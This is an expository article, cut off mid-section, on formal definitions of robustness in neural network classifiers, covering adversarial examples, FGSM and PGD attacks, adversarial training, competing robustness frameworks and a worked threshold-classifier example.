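# Formal definitions of robustness in neural networks and how adversarial robustness relates to the others

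## Background on classifiers, risk and perturbed inputs

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when its inputs change. An attacker may have altered the inputs on purpose, a cheap sensor may have added noise, or the model may now run in a hospital whose scanners differ from those that produced its training images. The word covers all of these cases, but each has its own mathematics, and a neural network that does well in one can do badly in another. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers had used the word for accuracy on held-out test images, accuracy on altered images, generalisation within or across domains, and resistance to attack. It found clear formal definitions only for resistance to attack.

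Two recent reports use "robust" in very different senses. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision model with "robust" image features and evaluates them on variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A simple linear classifier, trained on the model's features for ordinary ImageNet photographs, was tested on artistic renditions, sketches, and objects in unusual poses and settings, where it beat the older DINOv2 by 10, 6 and 13 percentage points respectively. It was also tested on images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. None of these tests involves an attacker. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models that are claimed to be robust in the sense that they withstand attack. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, labels 93.6% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, and 75.28% after an attack program has altered each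 picture, within a fixed limit, to cause a mistake. This test does not change the pictures' subject or style.

One network can be more robust than another to natural distribution shift (a change in the data that no attacker chose) but less robust to adversarial attack. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text descriptions, shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shift by up to 75%. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet networks of the same architecture. In one such pair, CLIP labelled 69.3% of artistic renditions correctly and the standard network 44.7%. Under an attack that only needs to query the network, CLIP's accuracy was 40.5% and the standard network's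 was 71.9%. CLIP's lower accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures (63.4% against 78.7%) accounts for only about half of that difference. Wang and colleagues also suspect that some of CLIP's advantage under natural shift comes from overlap between its training data and the test images.

The term "robustness" is also ambiguous in law. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but specifies no metric or threshold, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness*. They recommend separating "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". Answering either question precisely requires some technical terms.

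### Classifiers, loss and error

A classifier is a function f that assigns a label f(x) to every input x. In a neural network the function depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. An image is itself a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Theory treats the data as random: pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label come from a data distribution D, which in practice nobody knows in full. The clean error, or standard risk, is the probability that the classifier mislabels an unperturbed input from this distribution:

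clean error = P[f(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

A tiny change in θ usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so that number gives a training algorithm little guidance on how to adjust θ. Training therefore uses a loss function L(θ, x, y), which grows as the network's output for x matches the correct label y less well. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Risk is the expected loss over D. It equals the clean error when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

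Since D is unknown, people measure error on samples. The empirical error is the fraction of a given sample that the classifier mislabels. The generalisation gap is the error on the whole distribution minus the error on the training sample. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes the absolute value of this difference. Keeping the sign is useful because a positive gap then means the classifier does worse on new data than on its training data.

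For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the empirical error on n independent examples differs from the true error by t or more. The bound is 2·exp(−2nt²), which is about 0.0007 for 10,000 test images and t = 0.02. It does not apply to the error on the training sample, because the algorithm chose the classifier using that sample, so a gap can arise between the training error and the true error. Held-out test images avoid this problem, but the error on them does not measure how the classifier performs on inputs that D rarely or never produces.

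### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made such inputs a research subject in their own right in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, such that f(x + r) = l and x + r remained a valid image. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser that balanced the size of r against the network's loss on the label l. For every network and sample they studied, they found a barely visible change that caused a misclassification. They named the altered inputs "adversarial examples".

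One of their networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) had a small generalisation gap, with no errors on its training images and 1.64% on the test images, yet adversarial distortion averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise did much less damage. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Those built against a network with 200 units per hidden layer caused an error rate of 20.3% on a separately trained one with 100 units per layer, while somewhat stronger Gaussian noise caused no errors.

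In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes to an input can matter so much because deep networks are too linear. Early guesses were that the networks' extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Take a linear score w·x with n weights of average magnitude m, and let an attacker move each coordinate of x by at most ε. The attack that raises the score most moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds εmn to the score. Because this increase grows with n, a tiny ε can change the score a lot when x has many coordinates.

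With 1,000 weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the attack shifts the score by 1. Moving each coordinate by 0.01 in a random direction typically shifts it by only about 0.03, because most of the movements cancel. So a network can be quite stable under random noise but fail under a chosen change of the same size. The linear argument shows that high dimension is sufficient for adversarial examples. It does not by itself establish that linearity is their main cause in deep networks, though the success of attacks based on it is some evidence for that.

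### Perturbation sets and adversarial training

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm, which gives the length of a vector. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. A perturbation set is the set of altered versions of x that a robustness claim covers. The most common one is the ε-ball around x, which contains all points x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Perturbations in the CIFAR-10 result above were limited to an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value may change by up to 8.

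The choice of norm determines which perturbations are allowed. Bunzel also gives a CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing all of them by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ limit allows, produces a change of Euclidean length about 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays inside the ℓ2 ball but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither ball contains the other, so a guarantee for one does not imply a guarantee for the other.

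With a perturbation set S of allowed changes δ in place, the adversarial risk is the probability that at least one allowed change causes an error:

adversarial risk = P[f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ in S].

Here, y is the correct label of the original input. Adversarial risk cannot be lower than clean error, because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation.

To train for low adversarial risk, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the ordinary loss by the worst loss in the perturbation set and minimised its expectation:

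minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], for (x, y) drawn from D.

This is the min-max objective. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the expression inside the expectation is 1 exactly when some allowed change causes an error, so the objective becomes the adversarial risk. The min-max objective fixes a size limit and searches for the allowed change with the highest loss, whereas the 2013 formulation fixed the wrong outcome and searched for the smallest change that produced it.

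The inner problem is usually too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate the solution using the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the direction in input space that increases the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step to x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)). This is the linear attack described above with the gradient in place of the weights, and it requires one gradient computation.

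Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one. After every step, a projection Π returns the point to the perturbation set if it has left, so that xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))). Despite its name, PGD performs gradient ascent on the loss. Adversarial training runs such an attack on each batch of training inputs and then updates θ on the perturbed inputs as usual.

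Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM-perturbed images, which cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same maximum size, and the error was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. The 17.9% was measured against the same kind of one-step attack that supplied the training examples, and a stronger attack may well find more errors. Mądry and colleagues later trained against PGD instead. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10.

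The 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is the current counterpart of that 46%. The two numbers come from different attack suites, so the difference is only a rough measure of progress. Networks without such training are still easy to fool. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP models as still highly vulnerable to changes too small to see. When Wang and colleagues ran a many-step gradient attack on CLIP with changes limited to 8/255, accuracy on ImageNet pictures fell to zero for every version they tested.

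### The threshold example

All of these quantities are hard to compute for a real network but easy for a classifier whose input is a single number. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 10. The correct label is 1 if x is at least 5, and 0 otherwise. The classifier uses the wrong threshold and outputs 1 if x is at least 6, and 0 otherwise. Perturbations may move an input by up to ε = 0.5 in either direction, so the perturbation set of x is the interval from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5. (With one coordinate, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are the same.) The labeling rule and the classifier are both defined on the whole real line, so an input of 9.8 that moves to 10.2 still has a correct label and a prediction, although the data distribution never produces 10.2.

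The classifier and the correct rule disagree on inputs from 5 up to, but not including, 6. That interval is one tenth of the input range, so the clean error is 0.10.

That number depends only on the classifier, the correct rule and the data distribution. Stating how robust the classifier is requires further choices. The first is what counts as an error once an input has moved, for which the literature has competing tests. The second is the range of changes considered, here a shift of at most 0.5. The third is whether the classifier must be correct under every such change, under most of them, or only on average. The fourth is the data, which may be one input, a test set, or a whole distribution, possibly not the one that supplied the training sample. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) saw no consensus on what robustness to attack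 consists of and proposed a general scheme for writing such choices down. The two reports on DINOv3 and CIFAR-10 both count a wrong class label as an error, but they differ on the other three choices. The DINOv3 figures are averages over new image collections and a fixed list of corruptions. The CIFAR-10 figure is for the worst change that an attack could find within 8/255 of each picture in the original test set.

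## How to state a robustness objective completely

Nobody can check a robustness claim that leaves any of these choices unspecified. Three schemes published since 2021 list the choices as fields to fill in. One is suited to auditing a whole machine-learning system, another scores a trained classifier, and the third describes how to train one. Their fields overlap only partly, so describing the same result with all three is a good way to find missing details.

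### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The broadest scheme comes from Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*. They treat robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the distribution of inputs after deployment. The domain is the set of changes that the claim covers, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

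d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ t for every m in the domain,

where t is the tolerance and d is a chosen distance between values of the target. The notation do(M = m) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that someone sets M to the value m, as in an experiment, instead of merely observing that M has this value. Nobody has to carry out the interventions. The claim is that the target would stay within the tolerance if somebody did.

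For a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the target could be the model's accuracy, the modifier could be the distribution of incoming images, and the domain could be a list of X-ray devices that the training data did not cover. If the domain is instead a set of images that an attacker has altered, the claim is about adversarial robustness. If the target is the explanation that accompanies each diagnosis, the claim is no longer about accuracy. The modifier must come before the target in the process of building and using the model, because otherwise changing the modifier could not affect the target.

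Freiesleben and Grote see little sense in a domain that includes everything, because some deployment distribution will always make performance drop. Within the domain, every case counts equally, so a single bad case makes the robustness claim false, however unlikely that case is. An estimate of uncertainty would give an unlikely case little weight.

In the threshold example, suppose a badly calibrated sensor adds the same offset s to every input. The domain is all offsets from −0.5 to 0.5, and the target is accuracy, judged against the labels of the original inputs. The classifier switches to label 1 at an original input of 6 − s, so it mislabels the inputs between 5 and 6 − s. Its accuracy is 0.90 without an offset, 0.85 at s = −0.5 and 0.95 at s = 0.5. It is therefore robust with tolerance 0.05 but not 0.04.

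The offset of 0.5 makes the classifier better, but an ordinary distance still counts this as a change of 0.05. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, use nearly the same four parts but count only a loss of performance against the model. Most people probably want this when the target is accuracy. A distance makes more sense for a prediction or an explanation, where a change may be neither better nor worse.

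### A score for a finished classifier

The four-part scheme leaves the user to decide how to measure the target. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) gives a formula for classifiers, based on two postulates. The first is that robustness is separate from accuracy, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is maximally robust. The second is that robustness depends only on the classifier and the classification problem, not on the algorithm used to measure it. The success rate of a particular attack program is therefore only an estimate of a robustness property.

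Their formula starts from a perturbation kernel Q, which assigns to every input x a probability distribution Q(·|x) over altered inputs x′. For instance, Q may draw x′ uniformly from the ε-ball around x. The basic robustness of f at x is the probability that the prediction survives:

ρ(x) = Q(f(x′) = f(x) | x).

A function H then says how much credit a given survival probability earns, and a function G says how much each input counts. The overall score is

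R = ∫ H(ρ(x)) · G(x) dx.

Tibo and colleagues use two versions of H. With H(p) = p, the score is an average over perturbations. The other version sets H(p) to 1 if p = 1 and to 0 otherwise, so an input counts toward the score only if almost every perturbation leaves its prediction unchanged. For reasonably well-behaved classifiers, this means every perturbation, so the score measures robustness to adversarial examples. Averaging R over a family of kernels covers several perturbation sizes at once.

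They sort the resulting scores into three types by what the definition depends on:

- **Type 1** depends only on the classifier. An example is the average distance from a point in the input space to the nearest decision boundary (the place where the predicted label changes), with all points weighted equally. It is 2.6 in the threshold example.
- **Type 2** also depends on the distribution of inputs. Setting G to the density of that distribution gives the probability that a randomly drawn input has no adversarial example within distance ε.
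- **Type 3** depends on the true labels as well. Here Q only draws altered inputs that have the same true label as x.

The choice between types can matter a lot. The table below compares the threshold classifier with a correct one, which switches at 5, and with one that always outputs 0. Perturbations are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Average stability (type 2) | Stable under all perturbations (type 2) | Stable under all label-preserving perturbations (type 3) |
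|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 6 | 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Switches at 5 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Always outputs 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correct classifier does no better than the one with the wrong threshold on either type 2 score, because each has one decision boundary with one tenth of the inputs within 0.5 of it. The type 3 score distinguishes them because a perturbation that takes an input across 5 changes the true label, so the correct classifier's output should change too. The constant classifier gets the highest possible value on every score.

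A complete objective also specifies whether altered inputs have to look like real data. In an off-manifold version, Q can produce inputs that the data distribution never would, such as 10.2 in the threshold example. An on-manifold version draws x′ from the data distribution, restricted to the ball around x, so in that example x′ stays between 0 and 10. Tibo and colleagues consider the off-manifold version more relevant to malicious attacks and large distribution changes. The on-manifold version may be enough when the same population is only sampled differently.

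### From stable predictions to accurate ones

A score that ignores accuracy would be of little use if it said nothing about accuracy on altered inputs. Proposition 6 of Tibo and colleagues provides the connection. Let Y(x) be the true label of x, and draw an input x from the data and then an altered version x′ from Q. The proposition uses three numbers:

- α is the accuracy on unaltered inputs, P[f(x) = Y(x)].
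- ε is an upper bound on the probability that the true label changes, P[Y(x′) ≠ Y(x)]. (This ε is a probability and has nothing to do with the radius of a ball.)
- δ is the probability that the prediction changes, P[f(x′) ≠ f(x)]. It equals one minus the average-stability score.

The accuracy on altered inputs, judged against their own true labels, is then at least α − ε − δ.

To prove this, suppose f is correct at x, the true label stays the same, and the prediction stays the same. Then f(x′) = f(x) = Y(x) = Y(x′), so f is also correct at x′. An error at x′ therefore requires at least one of these three conditions to fail. The probability of this is no more than the sum of the three failure probabilities, which is at most (1 − α) + ε + δ. Subtracting this from 1 gives the result.

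In the threshold example with uniform noise, α is 0.90. The true label changes only if the noise moves an input across 5. An input at distance u from 5, with u below 0.5, crosses with probability 0.5 − u. Integrating this over both sides of 5 gives 0.25, and dividing by the length of the input range gives a 0.025 probability that the true label changes. The same calculation around 6 gives δ = 0.025. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 0.90 − 0.025 − 0.025 = 0.85.

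The true value is 0.90, because altered inputs are still spread evenly around the interval from 5 to 6 and so fall into it, and get the wrong label, one tenth of the time. The bound is too low because the alteration moves some inputs out of the interval. These inputs make up 2.5% of all cases and end up correctly labelled, but the bound subtracts them twice, once for the initial mistake and once for the change of label.

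Most work on attacks and image corruptions assumes that ε is zero, so the guaranteed accuracy becomes α − δ. Accuracy then cannot fall by more than the rate at which predictions change. This guarantee is informative when clean accuracy is high. The constant classifier in the table has a perfect stability score (δ = 0), but its clean accuracy α is 0.50, so the proposition guarantees an accuracy of only 0.50.

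### Training for two of these scores

Tibo and colleagues developed a training method for each of two very different settings of the formula. The first is robustness to small adversarial perturbations. For a given radius, an input counts as robust only if no perturbation within that radius changes its prediction, and the score averages over all radii. Because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, they instead trained a second network, the generator, alongside the classifier. Given an image, the generator learns to produce a similar image that the classifier labels differently. The classifier's loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty that is large when the generator's image is close to the original but receives very different class probabilities. Training alternates between updating the two networks.

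The experiments compared the new penalty with ordinary training and with an existing penalty by Hein and Andriushchenko on four image datasets. Both penalties were tuned to keep clean accuracy about the same, so that robustness could be compared separately from accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, clean accuracy was 91.15% with ordinary training, 90.61% with the existing penalty and 90.38% with the new one. The distance from each image to the decision boundary was estimated by running three attacks, searching along the line from the original to each attacked version for the point where the label changed, and taking the closest such point. The co-trained networks tended to have the highest scores.

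If this estimate is wrong, it is too large, because a better attack might find a closer point. A network could therefore score well just by making the three attacks work badly. The MNIST results give some reason to check for this, because one of the attacks found the closest point for 97.84% of images on the ordinary network but only 13.68% on the co-trained one, where PGD usually came closest. The co-trained network may still be more robust.

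The second setting is robustness to larger distribution shifts, where the goal is to preserve average accuracy and Q is unknown in advance. Tibo and colleagues left the classifier f unchanged and learned a map T that turns corrupted images back into clean ones, so that the system outputs f(T(x′)). To learn T, they trained two autoencoders, networks with an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that reconstructs it. The two networks share an encoder, but one decoder reconstructs clean images and the other reconstructs corrupted ones. T encodes a corrupted image and then decodes it with the clean-image decoder. Learning T requires no labels for the corrupted images and no matched pairs of clean and corrupted versions.

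With a separate map for each corruption, trained on 30,000 corrupted images, this raised a neural network's average accuracy on a suite of 15 corruptions of MNIST digits from 86.3% to 92.8%. The average for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, rose from 69.7% to 87.8%. The gains were uneven. The network's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 93.5% on digits overlaid with a stripe, but only from 52.6% to 56.3% on shifted digits. When training used just 128 corrupted images, accuracy on one kind of noise fell from 88.6% to 84.7%.

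Training on Gaussian noise instead gave even higher accuracy on stripes (95.6%), but it cut accuracy on fog from 93.9% to 64.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the map T, which was trained using unlabelled examples of the test corruptions. It is therefore relevant to a hospital that can collect images from its new scanner before relying on the model, but not to claims about corruptions that nobody has seen yet.

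### Does robustness include accuracy?

The formula deliberately gives the constant classifier a perfect score because it measures robustness separately from accuracy. Tibo and colleagues point out that researchers disagree on whether robustness conflicts with accuracy, and they attribute much of this disagreement to different concepts of robustness. Including accuracy in the definition of robustness would make it hard to ask whether the two conflict. Defining them separately does not imply that they do, and they can still be combined afterwards using Proposition 6.

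Freiesleben and Grote, like Ben Braiek and Khomh, instead consider ordinary generalisation (low error on new data from the training distribution) necessary for robustness but not sufficient. If a model lacks it, Freiesleben and Grote write, "robustness is the least of its problems." They argue that robustness is relative to a model's own initial state. If that state is poor, stability has little value, and the model will most likely do badly after a shift too.

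However, neither Ben Braiek and Khomh's formula nor Freiesleben and Grote's enforces the precondition of good ordinary performance. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score equal to accuracy on altered data divided by accuracy on clean data, so a model that falls from 95% to 90% scores 0.947. The constant classifier in the threshold example has an accuracy of 0.50 with or without noise, so it scores a perfect 1. It also satisfies Freiesleben and Grote's inequality with zero tolerance. A shift that changes the balance of classes would expose it, since its accuracy would drop to zero if all inputs after deployment were above 5. For other shifts, the objective must include a separate requirement of good ordinary performance.

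*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) proves that a robustness requirement can force a classifier to be constant. Suppose that the realistic inputs form a connected space, meaning that one can gradually turn any input into any other without leaving the space. Suppose also that whenever the model assigns a particular label to an input, it must keep that label under every change smaller than a fixed radius. Then the model assigns that label either to every input or to none.

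Under this definition, only a constant classifier is stable at every input. Suppose a classifier that is stable everywhere gives a label to one input but not to another. The two can be connected by a chain of inputs, each closer to the next than the radius. Each input in the chain must have the same label as the one before it, so the last must have the same label as the first, which contradicts the assumption. In the threshold example, steps of 0.4 lead from 0 to 10, and any classifier that uses both labels must switch somewhere on the way.

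The type 3 score avoids this result because it ignores perturbations that change the true label. This breaks every chain at 5, so the correct classifier can score 1.00. Hornischer considers an alternative that requires only that each input have some radius of stability, however small. *Robust Classification in ML* (2026) uses a definition of this kind, in which a classification is robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point. This definition doesn't refer to the true label, so it also keeps robustness separate from accuracy.

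Requiring only that a label be stable within some radius, however small, is very weak. A typical neural network computes a continuous score and labels an image "stop sign" when the score exceeds, say, 0.9. A score above 0.9 stays above 0.9 under sufficiently small changes to the image, so every "stop sign" label counts as robust regardless of how the network was trained. Hornischer finds this requirement too weak and a fixed radius too strong, and sees more promise in requiring stability with high probability.

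Much of the dispute is about which quantity should be called robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) defines "robustness" as the probability that the prediction stays the same when the input is altered, and "robustness accuracy" as the probability that the prediction on the altered input matches the original true label. Liu warns that confusing such definitions can produce claims that only seem to contradict each other. Under uniform noise, the threshold classifier has a robustness of 0.975 and a robustness accuracy of 0.90, while the constant classifier has 1 and 0.50. Reporting both numbers shows that the constant classifier is useless, whichever one is called robustness.

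### Reference distribution, ambiguity set and disambiguation

The dispute hardly arises in training, where the loss already compares predictions with correct labels. The scheme in Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, is about training objectives, and it has three blanks. The reference distribution P₀ is the training sample or some modified version of it. The ambiguity set U is a set of distributions around P₀ that the model might face. The disambiguation principle Φ says how to turn the losses under all these distributions into one number, for example by taking the largest. Training then means to

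minimise over θ: Φ over P′ in U of E[L(θ, x, y)], for (x, y) drawn from P′.

Many existing methods correspond to one way of filling in the blanks:

| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Training sample | Reference only | None needed |
| Vicinal risk minimisation | Sample with random noise around each input | Reference only | None needed |
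| Mixup | Blends of two examples and their labels | Reference only | None needed |
| Label smoothing | Sample with some probability moved from the given label to the others | Reference only | None needed |
| Label relaxation | Training sample | Labels with up to a set probability on other classes | Best case |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | Training sample | All distributions within a set distance | Worst case |
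| Distributionally favourable optimisation | Training sample | All distributions within a set distance | Best case |
| Group re-weighting | Sample with new weights for its groups | Reference only | None needed |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Sample with its own group proportions | Nearby group proportions | Worst case |

It makes sense to take the worst case over the ambiguity set for a shift that may happen after deployment, and the best case for damage that has already happened, such as wrong training labels, which the model should not fit. The distance that defines the set is often a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability mass has to move. Adversarial training is then the special case in which each input can move only within its own perturbation set.

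Once the objectives are stated completely, we can ask whether two methods do the same thing. Hanselle and colleagues answered this exactly for linear least squares, where the prediction is b + β·x and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the inputs adds σ²‖β‖² to the expected loss, because the noise has mean zero and only its squared term remains. Label smoothing multiplies the solution by a constant below 1.

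Mixup has no effect on the solution at all. Let r₁ and r₂ be the prediction errors on two examples. A blend with weights λ and 1 − λ has the error λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂. Averaging the square of this over all pairs gives

(1 − 2c) · (mean of r²) + 2c · (mean of r)², where c is the average of λ(1 − λ).

At the ordinary least-squares solution, the mean error is already zero thanks to the constant b. The same solution therefore minimises both terms.

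Some combinations are therefore redundant, because retuning one of the methods would give the same result. Mixup followed by Gaussian noise is equivalent to noise alone with its variance divided by 1 − 2c. If λ is uniform between 0 and 1, then c is 1/6, and the variance is effectively 1.5 times as large. Label smoothing and noise are generally not redundant, because smoothing shrinks all coefficients by the same factor, while noise shrinks them most in directions where the data vary least.

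These results do not carry over to neural networks. Hanselle and colleagues give a counterexample with three points, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the curve b + wx² fits perfectly with b = 0 and w = 1. An equal blend of the two outer points has input 0 and label 1, but the curve gives 0 there, so Mixup pulls the solution away from the perfect fit. They also found a counterexample for a linear model trained on cross-entropy. Whether combining methods is worthwhile for a deep network must therefore be tested empirically.

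To answer it, they trained an image network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption at medium severity. They tried all 32 combinations of five methods: Gaussian noise, Mixup, worst-case input perturbations, label smoothing, and re-weighting examples by their loss. Worst-case perturbations were the best single method. Combinations did better still, but three methods were enough. The best combination of three had an error of 15.7%, compared with 16.3% for all five.

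The results depended heavily on the data used to choose the settings. The table shows the average error on corrupted images for three ways of choosing them.

| Data used for choosing | Best single method | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 24.4% | 24.0% |
| Other groups of corruptions | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| The same group of corruptions as in the test | 14.0% | 12.2% |

Ordinary training gave an error of 25.1%. Using clean images to choose the method barely improved on this, because it did not lead to choosing worst-case perturbations. Those would have reached 19.5%, even when tuned on the same clean images.

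The same problem appeared with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score chatbot replies. Hanselle and colleagues trained one on comparisons of how helpful replies were and tested it on comparisons of how harmless they were. With ordinary training, it preferred the wrong reply 49.0% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Gaussian noise alone reduced this to 38.8%. But selection on the helpfulness data led to a different combination of methods, which was still wrong 47.4% of the time. With half of the harmlessness data available for selection, the error on the other half was 32.1%. This figure is optimistic for anyone who does not know the shift in advance. The scheme has no blank for the tuning data, but a claim about a trained model is hard to interpret without knowing which data were used.

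One test compared choices of Φ on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The rarest of its four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Accuracy on the worst group was 76.6% with ordinary training, 79.7% when training focused entirely on the worst group, and 82.4% with a setting in between. With three runs each, the difference between 79.7% and 82.4% could be due to chance.

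### One claim in all three schemes

Hanselle and colleagues also retrained several combinations five times each. Combining all five methods gave an average error of 16.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 24.6% for ordinary training. A natural summary is "the combination makes the network more robust to corruption."

In Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, the target is the error, the modifier is the corruption of the test images, and the domain is the 19 kinds of corruption at medium severity. The tolerance is still missing. Checking one requires the same network's error on clean images, but the reported comparison is between two networks. Their inequality must also hold for each kind of corruption separately, whereas 16.2% is an average. This matters because, across the 32 combinations, worst-case perturbations lowered the error on 15 kinds of corruption but raised it by 6.2 percentage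 points on reduced contrast and by 2.6 on fog. To make the claim about the average instead, one can define the domain as a single intervention that replaces the test set with an equal mixture of all 19 kinds.

For Tibo and colleagues' formula, Q picks one of the 19 kinds of corruption at random and applies it to the image, H(p) = p, and G is the density of the test images. The score would then be the share of predictions that corruption leaves unchanged, not the share that are correct. The error rate still limits the score, because if corruption never changes what a picture shows, a prediction can change only if it is wrong before or after corruption. If the clean error were 5%, at least 11.2% of predictions would have to change to account for the rise to 16.2%, and at most 21.2% could. The score would therefore lie between 0.788 and 0.888.

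In Hanselle and colleagues' scheme, the reference distribution is the training sample with added noise, blended pairs and smoothed labels. The ambiguity set contains small movements of the inputs and new weights for the examples. The principle is the worst case for the inputs and either the worst or best case for the weights, depending on tuning. They chose the settings using clean validation images. None of these choices refers to fog, blur or any other corruption in the test. The objective specifies what the network was trained to withstand, so the 19 corruptions have to be stated separately as the domain of the claim.

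## Deciding what counts as an error at a perturbed input

Suppose a robustness claim specifies the data and the perturbation set, and an attacker changes an input x into x′. Whether the output f(x′) is an error still depends on what we compare it with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature. Write c(x) for the true label of x, and let x′ range over all inputs within distance ε of x. The comparisons then give three risks:

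prediction-change risk = P[f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′]

corrupted-instance risk = P[f(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′]

error-region risk = P[f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′]

The min-max objective uses the corrupted-instance risk as its adversarial risk. Under the error-region definition, an attacker succeeds by moving x into the error region, which is the set of inputs where f and c disagree.

For each comparison, robustness can also be measured without ε, as the expected distance from a random input x to the nearest x′ that counts as an error.

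Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions that together make all three definitions coincide. Initial correctness means f(x) = c(x) for every input drawn from the data, which makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions the same. Truth proximity means c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ close to x, which makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions the same. Both assumptions are reasonable for invisible changes to clear photographs that the network already labels correctly, but neither holds in general.

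In the threshold example, initial correctness fails between 5 and 6, and truth proximity fails within 0.5 of 5. The table gives the risks for ε = 0.5, with the expected distances in brackets.

| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 6 | 0.10 (2.6) | 0.15 (2.55) | 0.20 (2.05) |
| Switches at 5 (perfect) | 0.10 (2.5) | 0.10 (2.5) | 0 (infinite) |
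| Always outputs 0 | 0 (infinite) | 0.50 (infinite) | 0.55 (1.25) |

For the classifier that switches at 6, a shift of up to 0.5 can change the prediction only for inputs between 5.5 and 6.5. The corrupted-instance risk also includes inputs between 5 and 5.5, which the classifier mislabels even without a shift. The error-region risk includes all of these and the inputs between 4.5 and 5. The classifier correctly gives 0 for those inputs, but a shift can move them past 5, where the correct output is 1 and the classifier still gives 0.

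The constant classifier again does perfectly when only a change of prediction counts as an error, which is why Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) object to such measures in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. The classifier's average corrupted-instance distance is also infinite, even though it mislabels half of the inputs. No shift of an input below 5 produces an error, so the distance for those inputs is infinite, and they occur with positive probability, which makes the average infinite.

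### Why a perfect classifier can count as non-robust

The perfect classifier has a risk of 0.10 under two of the definitions. Its output changes whenever a shift across 5 changes the true label, and both definitions count that change as an error.

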